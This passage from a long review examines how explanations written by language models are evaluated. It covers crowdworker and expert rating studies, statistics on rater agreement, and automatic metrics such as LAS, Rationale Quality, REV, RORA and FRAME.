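Two years later, a newer model did better against ECQA's explanations. *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks* (Mishra, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to explain answers that depend on facts the question doesn't state. A separate question-answering model chose the answer. The researchers then retrieved related facts from ConceptNet and put the five most relevant for each option in GPT-3.5's prompt, along with examples written by experts. They asked for an explanation that supported the chosen answer and refuted the others, as ECQA explanations do.

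Raters, who could see all the options this time, preferred GPT-3.5's explanations to ECQA's more often than not. The exact size of that preference is unclear because the percentages in the 2023 preprint add up to 105%, and raters agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance. The direction still matters because ECQA's explanations had tied with GPT-3's, and this comparison removed the disadvantage of hidden options.

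The cause of the improvement is less clear, because Mishra and colleagues changed the model, supplied outside facts and asked for refutations all at once. They acknowledge that the newer model may have contributed. CommonsenseQA's questions also come from ConceptNet, so the retrieved facts may sometimes have included the link a question was testing. The study also left out the questions that the answering model got wrong, which may have made the explanations look better.

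Raters cited factuality, sufficiency and thorough refutation as reasons for their choice. These reasons are more informative than a vote alone, but people who already like a text may also judge it to be factual. In the version published in 2024, Mishra and colleagues still conclude that the explanations need to be more concise and offer more new information, so readers can evidently prefer an explanation even when they find it repetitive.

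An automatic test from the same period had a broadly similar result. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's explanations were about as useful as ECQA's to another language model answering the questions. The test did not measure people's preferences.

More recent studies also compare models' explanations with one another. In *It Helps to Take a Second Opinion* (2025), two paid annotators judged explanations that two variants of a small language model had written and refined. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), Palta, Rankel and colleagues asked four annotators to choose among explanations by two versions of GPT-4o and two of Llama 3.1, all from 2024. The annotators saw 40 question-and-answer pairs, with arguments for and against each answer, and found the choice difficult because the texts were so similar. A preference between two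 such texts is less informative than a preference between GPT-3's sentence and a fragment from CoS-E. A current model would probably beat crowdworkers by more than GPT-3.5 did, but these studies don't measure that.

Palta and colleagues ran their small comparison to choose the model whose arguments people would find most convincing, so they asked annotators to pick the explanation that was both the best and the "most believable". They then used model-written arguments in a larger study, which collected 3,000 human judgments of how plausible answers were. On average, people rated an answer as more plausible after reading an argument for it and less plausible after reading an argument against it. An explanation that appeals to readers can therefore change what they think of the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues had told their raters to treat the answer as settled, so their experiment could not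 detect this effect.

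## Studies that rate factuality, support and new information separately

A vote for one explanation over another doesn't show what the rater liked about it. Wiegreffe and colleagues wondered whether their raters were comparing only grammar, so they ran a second study in which raters judged one explanation at a time and answered a separate question about each quality. GPT-3's explanations scored very high on grammar and factuality but much lower on new information and support for the answer.

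### The questionnaire

For each task, Mechanical Turk workers rated 250 explanations that GPT-3 wrote when prompted with researcher-written examples, along with the human explanations of the same items from CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI. Three workers rated each explanation, typically taking about a minute. The researchers had tried three or four versions of the questions to find the wording that produced the most agreement.

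Raters judged factuality and grammar first, seeing only the explanation, and couldn't change these answers after they saw the question. If a rater needed more information to judge whether the explanation was true, the researchers counted this against its *generality* and recorded no factuality score from that rater. CoS-E contains many fragments, and for 119 of its 250 explanations no rater would say whether the text was true, so its factuality score describes only the other 131.

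The factuality score therefore measures how often explanations seemed true to crowdworkers. Wiegreffe and colleagues partly intended this, since they link the question to the idea that a good explanation fits what the receiver already believes.

The form's main worked example also set a lenient standard. Its explanation says that a lantern that isn't for sale is probably in a house because people keep "furniture, such as lanterns" at home for personal use. The researchers gave "generally true" as the correct rating and counted the claim that lanterns are furniture as a new fact. A strict rater might well have called the statement only partially true.

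Raters then saw the question and the gold label, and judged new information, support and sufficiency, in that order. For CommonsenseQA, raters who found no new information gave no support rating, which affects the scores below. To measure support, the researchers asked whether the new information was relevant to justifying the answer. They deliberately let raters decide what "relevant" meant, citing psychological work in which explanations are good only to the extent that people find them satisfying. The support ratings could therefore partly reflect general approval of the explanation.

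Seventeen people took the first version of the qualifying exam, and their answers matched the researchers' on 5 to 14 of the 18 questions. The researchers set the pass mark at the median, 11, so a qualified rater could disagree with them on more than a third of the questions.

### The scores

Scores run from -1 to 1. For yes-or-no questions, "no" counts as -1 and "yes" as 1, so the mean is 0 when half the ratings are "yes" and 0.5 when about three-quarters are. For the amount of information, -1 means "not enough", 0 means "enough" and 1 means "too much".

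| Explanations | Factuality | Grammar | New information | Label support | Amount | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, CommonsenseQA | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | -0.1 | 0.5 |
| CoS-E | 0.5 | -0.3 | 0.1 | -0.3 | -0.5 | -0.9 |
| ECQA | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3, SNLI | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 | -0.1 | -0.2 | 0.0 |
| e-SNLI | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | -0.1 | 0.7 |

For CommonsenseQA, raters found new information in GPT-3's explanations about 55% of the time and in ECQA's about 80% of the time. The label support scores leave out ratings that found nothing new. The gap in these scores looks smaller, at 0.5 for GPT-3 and 0.7 for ECQA, and the statistical evidence for it is weak (the paper reports only p < 0.1). Multiplying the share of ratings that found new information by the share of those that found it relevant gives a rough estimate of how often raters found information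 that was both new and relevant. ECQA has a substantial advantage on this measure, at about 68% compared with 41% for GPT-3.

CoS-E explanations score the same as GPT-3's for new information, even though Sun and colleagues found that most CoS-E explanations add no useful background knowledge. Both findings can hold because an irrelevant remark can still be new. To explain why a cat can meow, one CoS-E entry states that "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal". This is true and isn't in the question, but it has nothing to do with meowing. A score for new information is therefore of little use without a score for support.

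In *REV*, a model trained on CoS-E similarly wrote explanations that generally supported the labels but added little new information. The paper suggests that the model had learned from poor examples. Poor examples can't be the whole reason, because GPT-3 often restated the question even though it had the researchers' own explanations to imitate.

The SNLI results are less favourable to GPT-3. Raters thought its explanations supported the label about 45% of the time, compared with 60% for e-SNLI. They accepted half of GPT-3's explanations and about 85% of e-SNLI's. Oddly, raters accepted e-SNLI's explanations far more often than they said the explanations supported the label. Either many people accept an explanation that doesn't justify the answer, or the question about support confused them. SNLI explanations often depend on a small step that seems too obvious to count as a reason. In one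 e-SNLI entry, the explanation is that children must be present because someone can see them smiling and waving.

### Why raters accepted ECQA less often

ECQA's explanations scored higher than GPT-3's on new information and label support, but raters accepted about 55% of them, compared with 75% of GPT-3's. In the head-to-head comparison, raters had preferred each about equally often. If approval closely tracked support and new information, raters would have favored ECQA's explanations in both cases.

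One likely reason is that raters again couldn't see the wrong answer options. Sun and colleagues found that every ECQA explanation begins with the correct option before discussing the others, so only the opening would have seemed relevant. ECQA was also the only set for which raters often chose "too much" when rating the amount of information, which fits this account. Wiegreffe and colleagues explain ECQA's score of 0.5 on that measure the same way.

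The acceptability form should have prevented this problem for ECQA, since one adequate part was enough for acceptance. Raters may have ignored this rule, or some may have worked from earlier instructions, since the form marks the rule as new.

Grammar may be another reason. Raters called nearly all of GPT-3's explanations grammatical, but only about 55% of ECQA's. One ECQA entry begins, "Math problem is an arithmetical problem of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division." The meaning is clear, but the missing article makes it look careless. The instructions on the acceptability form were to ignore minor mistakes, but people may find that hard when the mistakes make the writer seem less competent.

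ECQA also scored lower on factuality, at 0.6 against 0.8. An explanation that discusses five options makes more claims than one about a single option, and a rater who doubts just one claim may choose "partially true". Length alone probably didn't lower ECQA's ratings, since people sometimes prefer longer explanations. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), a study of explanations for recommendations, human ratings rose with word count (a correlation of 0.46). ECQA's extra words dealt with options its raters couldn't see, so the raters may have seen those words as padding.

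ECQA's low acceptance might reflect poor explanations, poor English or a rating form that didn't show what the explanations were about. The study can't separate these causes. To do that, researchers would have to show the answer options to some raters and hide them from others, and correct the grammar in half of the explanations.

### How closely acceptance followed the separate ratings

Wiegreffe and colleagues also measured how strongly each quality correlated with acceptability across all five sets of explanations, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if two sets of ratings rank the explanations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

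| Quality | Correlation with acceptability | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.31 | 3,750 |
| Generality | 0.25 | 3,750 |
| Label support | 0.22 | 2,943 |
| Factuality | 0.17 | 2,958 |
| Amount of information | 0.16 | 1,761 |
| New information | 0.05 | 3,750 |

These correlations are all small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. That share is just under 10% for grammar, 5% for label support, 3% for factuality and a quarter of 1% for new information. All six correlations are statistically significant, but with thousands of ratings even a trivial correlation can be significant. The test also treats every rating as independent, although three people rated each explanation and some workers rated many explanations.

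Taken at face value, the table suggests that approval is a poor substitute for the separate criteria. Someone who knew only that a rater had accepted an explanation could infer almost nothing about whether it added information, not much about whether it was true, and slightly more about whether it was grammatical.

But the real relationships are probably stronger. The researchers collected acceptability ratings in a separate run, so the person who accepted or rejected an explanation was often not the person who had rated its factuality or support. If one rater accepts an explanation because it seems relevant, and another rejects it because it seems irrelevant, relevance affects both decisions. Pairing the first rater's relevance rating with the second rater's decision would hide that effect.

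The size of this effect depends on how reliable the ratings are. In the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two ratings' reliabilities. If both ratings had a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.2. Many of the ratings in this study were less consistent than that.

Combining the five sets may have had the opposite effect. CoS-E's explanations were often ungrammatical, and raters accepted only about 5% of them. Mixing them with better explanations would make grammar appear to matter even if it did not influence which explanations raters accepted within each set. Separate correlations for each set would have shown whether this happened, but the paper reports only the combined figures.

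The ranking of the qualities is also uncertain. The figure for label support leaves out every CommonsenseQA explanation in which the rater found nothing new, and a lack of support might have mattered most in those. The very low figure for new information may combine opposite effects, since readers could welcome a relevant new fact and dislike an irrelevant one. The correlations show that approval often didn't match the separate ratings in this study, but they don't show how much an individual reader cares about truth or support.

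### How far raters agreed

The usual measure of agreement in these studies is Krippendorff's alpha. It compares how much raters disagreed with how much they would have disagreed if someone had shuffled all their ratings at random among the explanations:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means raters disagreed more than expected by chance. In the head-to-head comparisons, alpha was between 0.2 and 0.5, which Wiegreffe and colleagues describe as low to moderate. It varied much more for the separate ratings.

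| Explanations | Factuality | Grammar | New information | Label support | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, CommonsenseQA | 0.32 | -0.01 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| CoS-E | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| ECQA | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3, SNLI | 0.57 | 0.39 | -0.01 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| e-SNLI | 0.23 | 0.37 | -0.14 | -0.12 | 0.15 |

Alpha can be low even when raters agree on almost every item. Raters called nearly all of GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations grammatical, yet alpha for grammar was -0.01. Suppose two people each rate 100 explanations and call all but two grammatical, but they object to different ones. They agree on 96 of the 100, but because almost every answer is "yes", randomly shuffled ratings would agree about as often, and alpha comes out slightly below zero. With so few objections, alpha depends almost entirely on whether the raters object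 to the same explanations.

Skewed answers may partly explain the low alpha values for ECQA's new information and label support, since 80% or more of those ratings were "yes". They can't explain the negative values for the same two questions on e-SNLI, where only about 60% of ratings were "yes" and raters really did disagree. Alpha can fall below zero when some workers habitually say "yes" and others habitually say "no", so that most explanations split the panel. Skew also can't explain the alpha of 0.04 for the acceptability of ECQA's explanations, because those ratings were divided almost evenly. Raters agreed very little on which explanations were acceptable.

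Annotators agree most about CoS-E, on both new information and label support. It contains some usable sentences among a lot of nonsense, and people can easily tell the two apart. They find it harder to agree when every explanation is fluent and roughly on topic, as explanations from newer models usually are.

The paper's overall agreement figures are higher, at 0.48 for CommonsenseQA and 0.31 for SNLI. The researchers calculated them by pooling the ratings of every quality, which gives raters credit for agreeing that explanations are generally grammatical and generally lack new information, even if they disagree about which ones are ungrammatical or lack new information. For GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations, the overall figure is 0.38, and only one of the seven separate figures is higher. The researchers also removed and replaced workers whose ratings substantially lowered alpha, which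 would make agreement look higher than it was.

Raters didn't reliably agree more on separate questions than on a single overall verdict. For GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations, they agreed more about support than about acceptability. For its SNLI explanations, they agreed reasonably well about acceptability (0.52) and hardly at all about support (0.04). Separate questions make it clearer what researchers are trying to measure, but raters may still interpret each question differently.

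Disagreement among raters also makes it risky to report a single percentage. All three raters accepted 46.3% of GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations, while at least two of the three accepted 77.9%. From the same ratings, a writer could cite the first figure to call the explanations mostly unacceptable or the second to call them mostly acceptable.

Averages over hundreds of ratings can be informative even when individual ratings are noisy, if the same sort of people rate each set. Wiegreffe and colleagues had each set rated in a separate batch, by 13 workers for GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations and 19 for ECQA's. At least ten of the 19 rated seven or fewer ECQA explanations, so the other nine supplied more than 90% of the ratings. If those nine were unusually strict or generous, ECQA's averages would reflect that. The gap in new information is probably too large to dismiss, but the small differences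 between GPT-3 and e-SNLI are much less reliable.

### Checking an explanation against a text

Giving raters a source to check explanations against can reduce the influence of their own beliefs. *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (2023) used Reddit posts as the source for explanations of how people felt about the situations they had described. Raters read each post and judged the explanation's factuality, meaning whether it reflected the post accurately, then rated justification and usefulness separately. ChatGPT did about as well as the human writers, and slightly better on factuality and usefulness. The study left out explanations of ratings that a model had got clearly wrong, so it didn't test how models justify their mistakes.

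*Tell Me Why* (Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues, 2024) used a similar approach for public health claims. Five annotators judged whether explanations contradicted the accompanying text, contradicted themselves, left out important information or added information from elsewhere. They also noted repetition and said which label the explanation suggested. The 572 judgements took around 250 hours, or about 26 minutes each, compared with roughly a minute each in the GPT-3 study.

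Scores depended heavily on which criteria the researchers combined. When GPT-4 received the label and no worked examples, 77% of its explanations suggested the right label, left out nothing important and added nothing from outside. Only 37% also avoided contradictions and repetition. The model repeated the claim in 44% of its explanations. Zarharan and colleagues point out that a model can suggest the right label merely by repeating the claim. This is called label leakage, and only a further criterion would penalize it. In one case, a Llama model explained that the US government's child-abduction alert programme had kept running during a shutdown by stating that it "was not shut down".

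Only 19% of the journalists' original explanations met all seven criteria, a lower share than for any model. This doesn't mean the journalists explained things badly, because extra information counted as a fault and half of their explanations contained some. Journalists normally consult several sources. The models also worked from summaries written by GPT-3.5, so a journalist's explanation could include a true detail that had been left out of the summary.

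This rule reverses the one in the GPT-3 study, where information from outside the question earned credit. Each rule suits its task, because a commonsense explanation needs to supply an unstated fact, whereas a fact-check is safer if it sticks to its source. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also uses a rating form that marks explanations down for elements that don't appear in the input, but it groups this fault with repetition, irrelevance and violations of common sense under "non-redundancy". A low score could therefore mean either that an explanation repeated itself or that it introduced something new. Researchers can't compare scores across studies merely because the criteria have similar names.

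Agreement in the public health study ranged from 71% on missing information to more than 94% on extra information and internal repetition. These figures are much higher than the alphas above, but they are percentages not corrected for chance agreement. If 90% of explanations contained no extra information, two people answering at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time. Annotators who have a text to check and plenty of time may well agree more than crowdworkers do, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

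### Lay and expert raters

Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, compared expert and lay ratings of the same explanations. They started from conversations in which a system used fixed templates to explain an AI's decision about a loan or about someone's risk of diabetes. They then had an OpenAI model write new replies from the same information (the paper gives the model as GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another). Nine AI experts and eleven laypeople rated both versions from 1 to 5.

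| Raters | Quality | Template | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Experts | Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 |
| Laypeople | Factual correctness | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Laypeople | Usefulness | 2.49 | 3.94 |

Experts rated the model's replies as clearly less factual than the templates. Laypeople rated them as slightly more factual, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). The study therefore shows that laypeople didn't share the experts' view that the templates were more factual, but it doesn't establish that they held the opposite view.

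On average, experts and laypeople gave the model's replies almost the same score for factual correctness, but their scores for the templates differed by nearly a full point. Feustel and colleagues suggest that laypeople may mistake fluency for correctness. Based on these averages, though, laypeople seem to have underrated accurate text that was dry and technical at least as much as they overrated fluent text that contained errors.

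Laypeople were clearly more generous to the model than experts were on one type of explanation, which described how much each piece of information, such as a person's income or blood sugar, had contributed to the decision. The researchers had reversed the direction of a bar chart to make it easier for users, and the model sometimes misread which bars counted for and which against. Experts gave the model's replies 2.35 for factual correctness, compared with 4.55 for the templates. Laypeople gave the model's replies 3.29 and still preferred them overall. Because the researchers knew what the model had got wrong, this is a rare case in which the ratings can be compared with actual errors, and the experts' scores reflected those errors much better.

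The experts also generally preferred the model's replies and rated them more useful and plausible, but marked them down for accuracy. This is good evidence for asking about each quality separately, because a preference vote from the same experts would have favoured the model and hidden a fault they had noticed.

The study is small, and its ratings of factual correctness were very inconsistent. Even among the three most consistent raters in each group, alpha was 0.02 for experts and 0.04 for laypeople, compared with about 0.4 to 0.6 for coherence and usefulness. Experts gave nearly all the templates high marks, and this skew may partly explain the low alpha. Raters also had to treat any information outside the supplied context as incorrect, even if it was true, and they may have applied this rule differently. Technical faults hid some charts, and only three experts and four laypeople completed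 all 20 dialogues. The statistical tests treat the ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

A newer study, *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, gives further reason to doubt that lay people's ratings can be used to identify false explanations. People gave their highest ratings to explanations that couldn't have been correct about the user's tastes or how the recommender worked, while language models used as raters preferred explanations generated only from the user's history. The human raters presumably couldn't spot the false claims, so asking them to rate factuality separately might not have helped unless they also had the facts.

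Averaging laypeople's ratings can recover some of what individual raters miss, so a panel can be more informative than its members' disagreements suggest. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) asked laypeople and experts to rate replies that offered emotional support, which raise a similar problem although they aren't explanations. Agreement between pairs of laypeople ranged from 0.08 to 0.27, depending on the quality they were rating. Agreement between two experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, but the study used a different statistic for experts, so the figures aren't directly comparable. When the researchers averaged the lay ratings, agreement with the experts' average rose to between 0.41 and 0.53. Laypeople may still share a mistake, which averaging wouldn't correct.

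Experts' opinions can also change once they have read enough examples. In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) asked 15 AI researchers how useful and trustworthy they would find a system that explained why it had classified a text as abusive. The participants then saw a sample of 70 texts with explanations from several models and answered again. Usefulness ratings fell by 48% and trustworthiness ratings by 64%.

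The direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Before the exercise, most answers on trustworthiness were "moderately trustworthy" or "neutral". A 64% fall from there would put the average near the bottom of the five-point scale, yet the paper gives the share who chose the lowest score only as above 30%. The models were also small and weak by current standards; the largest had seven billion parameters. The study had no lay group, so it can't show whether expertise made people more critical or whether anyone would have lost trust after reading so many poor explanations.

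The participants judged the human reference explanations just as harshly. Di Bonaventura and colleagues had made these by putting existing annotations into a fixed template, and the participants did not consider 39% of them good. When asked what a good explanation would look like, 11 of the 15 said it should make sense in terms of human reasoning, meaning that it should be relevant, thorough and logically sound. Three said it should match the model's reasoning instead. Most of these experts therefore wanted something close to label support and sufficiency, and only a few wanted faithfulness.

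## Automatic measures of support, new information and factual accuracy

Collecting human ratings is slow, and raters often disagree, so researchers have also tried to score explanations automatically. Early scores such as BLEU measured how many words and phrases an explanation shared with a human-written one. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, objected that an explanation can resemble a human one without supporting what the model did. Newer measures use a second model in place of the human reader and record how much the explanation helps it predict the label. These measures have become better at distinguishing reasons from restatements of the label, but they don't measure whether the reasons are true.

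### Gains in accuracy

Researchers call the second model a *proxy*. The simplest of these measures is Rationale Quality, from *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020). One proxy learns to predict the gold label from the question alone, and another learns to predict it from the question and the explanation together. The score for one explanation is:

Rationale Quality = 1[y* | x, r] − 1[y* | x]

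Here x is the question, r is the explanation and y* is the gold label. Each term is 1 if the proxy predicts the gold label and 0 if it doesn't, so an explanation can score 1, 0 or −1. The average over a dataset is the proxy's gain in accuracy from the explanations. If the proxy gets 60 of 100 questions right without explanations and 85 right with them, Rationale Quality is 0.25.

An explanation can most easily help the proxy by stating the answer. For example, "After peeing, the bladder is empty" could raise this score as much as a sentence about the bladder's muscular wall.

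Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), proposed by Hase and colleagues, partly corrects for this. LAS sorts explanations into two groups, according to whether a proxy can predict the label from the explanation alone. It then averages the gain within each group and takes the mean of the two averages. Rationale Quality, published the same year, is a variant of LAS.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the label and raise the proxy's accuracy by 0.10, while the other 20 don't leak it and lower accuracy by 0.05. The raw gain is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.07. LAS gives the two groups equal weight, so the adjusted gain is only (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.025.

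The adjustment only changes the weights, so leaking explanations still earn credit. It also makes the score unstable when one group is small. If only two explanations in 100 don't leak, those two determine half the result, and if all of them leak, the second group is empty and LAS is undefined. The sorting is also crude, because an explanation that gives a clear enough reason for the proxy to infer the answer is counted as leaking, even if it never names the answer.

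LAS also differs in that its proxy learns to predict the original model's answer, right or wrong, whereas Rationale Quality always uses the gold label. If a model wrongly answers that the bladder is "full", and its explanation changes the proxy's prediction from "empty" to "full", the explanation scores 1 on LAS and −1 on Rationale Quality. Researchers can use LAS to test whether an explanation fits the model's answer, and Rationale Quality to test whether it supports the correct one.

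Neither measure gives any credit for an explanation if the proxy already had the right label, so a zero could mean that the explanation was useless or that the question was easy. When *REV* applied both measures to the 250 GPT-3 explanations that Wiegreffe and colleagues had collected for CommonsenseQA, 56% scored zero on LAS and 60% on Rationale Quality.

### Comparing an explanation with an empty one

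REV, the measure that paper proposes, uses probabilities instead of right and wrong answers, and compares each explanation with a vacuous one. A model first turns the question and label into a statement, called *b*. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The researchers then train two evaluators on human explanations and gold labels. One, g′, predicts the label from b alone, and the other, g, predicts it from b and the explanation r. The score is:

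REV = −log g′[b](y) + log g[r, b](y)

Each term contains the probability that an evaluator assigns to the label y. REV is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the probability with the explanation to the probability without it. The invented figures below illustrate this with natural logarithms.

| Explanation | Probability from b alone | Probability with the explanation | REV |
|---|---|---|---|
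| Gives a good reason | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Restates the question and answer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Points to another answer | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.98 |

REV is based on *conditional mutual information*, a measure from information theory of how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another, given what we already know. Calculating it exactly would require the true probabilities, which nobody has. REV estimates only the information that a chosen type of model can extract, so its scores depend on the model used as the evaluator.

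Although b contains the answer, it doesn't make the evaluator certain, because for CommonsenseQA the evaluator doesn't get the question or the options separately. It has to identify which words in the mushroom sentence are the label, and an explanation can help by repeating them. The researchers tested this with 250 knowledge-base sentences that contained the label but didn't necessarily explain it. These sentences had an average REV score of 0.26, compared with 1.14 for human explanations of the same answers. REV clearly separates the two groups, but naming the label seems to raise the score by itself.

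REV also has a ceiling. No probability can exceed 1, so if g′ gives the label a probability of 0.80 from b alone, the highest possible score is 0.22. If it gives 0.99, the highest is 0.01. This ceiling is probably at least part of the reason e-SNLI's human explanations average only 0.08, compared with 0.79 for ECQA's. In e-SNLI, b is a paraphrase of "premise implies hypothesis" or something similar, which nearly reveals the label and leaves little for an explanation to add. *REV* attributes the low average to the explanations, describing most of them as templates. But Camburu and colleagues had screened for templates when they collected e-SNLI, and raters later judged that about 60% of its explanations supported the label.

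### REV and human ratings on ECQA

The researchers compared the three measures on ECQA's human explanations and on three sets written by T5, an older language model that Sun and colleagues also used. In one set, T5 explained the gold label. In the others, it chose its own answer, either before or after writing the explanation. The human explanations scored highest on all three measures. The vacuous statements also scored high on LAS and Rationale Quality but low on REV, whose formula nearly guarantees that result.

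Crowdworkers then judged the same four sets for 230 questions. They said whether each explanation justified the answer and, if so, how much information it added. They ranked the human explanations first, followed by T5's explanations of the gold label, those it wrote after choosing an answer, and those it wrote before choosing one. REV produced the same order, but LAS and Rationale Quality reversed the last two.

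This is modest evidence for REV. There were only four sets to rank, and REV's averages for the two sets in dispute were 0.58 and 0.56. But four different evaluator models produced the same order, which makes a chance result less likely. The crowdworkers didn't rate the vacuous statements, because the researchers had trained them to recognize such statements. The study therefore had no independent human test of the biggest difference between REV and the other measures.

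REV's scores for individual explanations are less convincing. In one of the paper's examples, T5's explanation for why old pictures are kept in an attic is that an attic is where old pictures are kept. This scores 0.34, slightly higher than the 0.32 for a human explanation that people travel to space in a specially designed vehicle called a space shuttle. In another example, T5's explanation mostly restates the claim that doing housework all day makes you tired, and it scores 1.36.

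### Training the evaluator to ignore leaks

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found a likely reason for such scores. REV's evaluator doesn't receive the question, so an explanation that merely repeats the question gives it new information. In their experiment, repeating the question scored 0.436, while ECQA's human explanations averaged only 0.284 in the researchers' own REV calculation.

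Their own measure, RORA, compares the explanation with the question alone:

RORA = average of log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x)

Without further changes, an explanation consisting of "The answer is True" would do very well on this formula. Jiang and colleagues therefore train the evaluator behind the first term to ignore leaks, in three steps:

1. A small, simple model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. Because it is too weak to reason, it relies on giveaway words, and the researchers estimate how much each word contributed to its predictions.
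2. Another model rewrites the giveaway words to suit each possible label and leaves the rest of the explanation alone. "The answer is True" might become "The answer is False", although the correct label is still "True".
3. The evaluator trains on all these versions, with a penalty for relying on patterns that work in some versions but not in others.

Deleting the giveaway words would be easier, but the gap can itself be a clue. In English, "not" usually follows an auxiliary verb such as "did", so a blank after "did" suggests a negative. Models learned to use clues like this in pilot experiments.

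To test the measures, Jiang and colleagues took human explanations and made three other versions of each. One added the answer to the end, one only restated the question and answer, and one gave only the answer. They used ECQA and StrategyQA. StrategyQA is a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. A good measure should give similar scores to the original explanation and the version with the answer added (the first two columns of the table), and much lower scores to the other two.

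| Dataset | Measure | Human | Human plus answer | Restatement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| StrategyQA | REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| StrategyQA | LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| StrategyQA | Rationale Quality | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| ECQA | RORA | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.325 | 0.025 |
| ECQA | REV | 0.284 | 0.271 | 0.013 | −0.010 |
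| ECQA | LAS | 0.365 | 0.373 | 0.425 | 0.506 |
| ECQA | Rationale Quality | 0.425 | 0.432 | 0.402 | 0.432 |

The scales differ, so scores can only be compared within a row. RORA is the only measure that passes on both datasets. REV passes on ECQA but fails on StrategyQA, where the vacuous statement "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" reveals that the label is "True". LAS scores a restatement above a human explanation on both datasets. The three steps account for RORA's success on StrategyQA. When Jiang and colleagues left them out, the bare answer scored 0.673 and the human explanations 0.121.

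RORA also scores a restatement on ECQA at 0.325, not far below the 0.398 it gives the human explanations in CoS-E. The small gap may be accurate, since Sun and colleagues found that nearly nine in ten CoS-E explanations added no background knowledge.

Jiang and colleagues then scored explanations from four models on StrategyQA. RORA ranked GPT-4 first, followed by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Flan-T5, and crowdworkers gave the same order. Rationale Quality did too, although it handles leaks poorly, while REV put GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 last. For individual explanations, RORA's correlation with the human ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings, so RORA is more useful for comparing models than for judging a particular explanation.

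GPT-4's explanations scored 0.283, more than twice the human score. The human explanations for StrategyQA list relevant facts without spelling out the reasoning, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4 explains better than people do.

Researchers using RORA also have to set how strongly a word must predict the label before it counts as a leak, and how large the training penalty should be. If the penalty is too large, the evaluator ignores the good reasons along with the leaks, and every score falls towards zero. Jiang and colleagues found that the ranking of the four models stayed the same over a fairly wide range of settings.

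### Testing the measures themselves

*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) proposed three rules, or *axioms*, for checking measures of this kind. It predates RORA and tests the general designs behind LAS and Rationale Quality, without LAS's adjustment for leaks. All three axioms use the model's predicted label as a stand-in for an explanation, because nothing could be more consistent with a label than the label itself.

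- The label should score higher than any other explanation.
- The score should stay about the same if someone rewords the label without changing its meaning, and change a lot if the meaning changes.
- The score should not depend on how accurate the original model is, or on whether its answer was right.

The table gives results for e-SNLI in percentage points. The first two figures should be high and the third should be low.

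| Design | Gain from the label itself | Change when its meaning changes | Gap between right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on gold labels (like Rationale Quality) | −1.7 | 40.5 | 20.2 |
| Proxy trained on the model's answers (like LAS) | 9.1 | 5.2 | 33.0 |
| The same, but with no earlier training | 54.8 | 40.8 | 1.9 |

The first two designs fail because their proxies start from a language model already trained on large amounts of text, so they can often predict the answer without help. Giving such a proxy the label then helps it little when the original model was right, and much more when the original model was wrong. Chan and colleagues instead used a proxy with no earlier training, which did best on the first and third axioms. On both versions of CoS-E that they tested, however, the design trained on gold labels responded much more strongly to changes in meaning.

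In a test of the same idea with people, five annotators predicted a model's answers to 50 CoS-E questions, first in plain English and then in a simple cipher that turned "hello" into "ifmmp", which kept them from using what they already knew. Seeing the predicted label raised their accuracy by 52 points in plain English and 72 in cipher.

The first axiom requires a measure to give its top score to an explanation that only repeats the label, such as "empty" for the label "empty". This conflicts with what most people want from an explanation, and a measure of new information should reject such a text. RORA fails this axiom by design, which is a strength. Chan and colleagues concede that a label reveals very little about anyone's reasoning, and they conclude that researchers should move beyond measures of consistency between explanation and label. FRAME can show whether a measure reliably detects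 that consistency, but a measure could satisfy all three axioms and still give high scores to explanations that add nothing.

### High scores for false explanations

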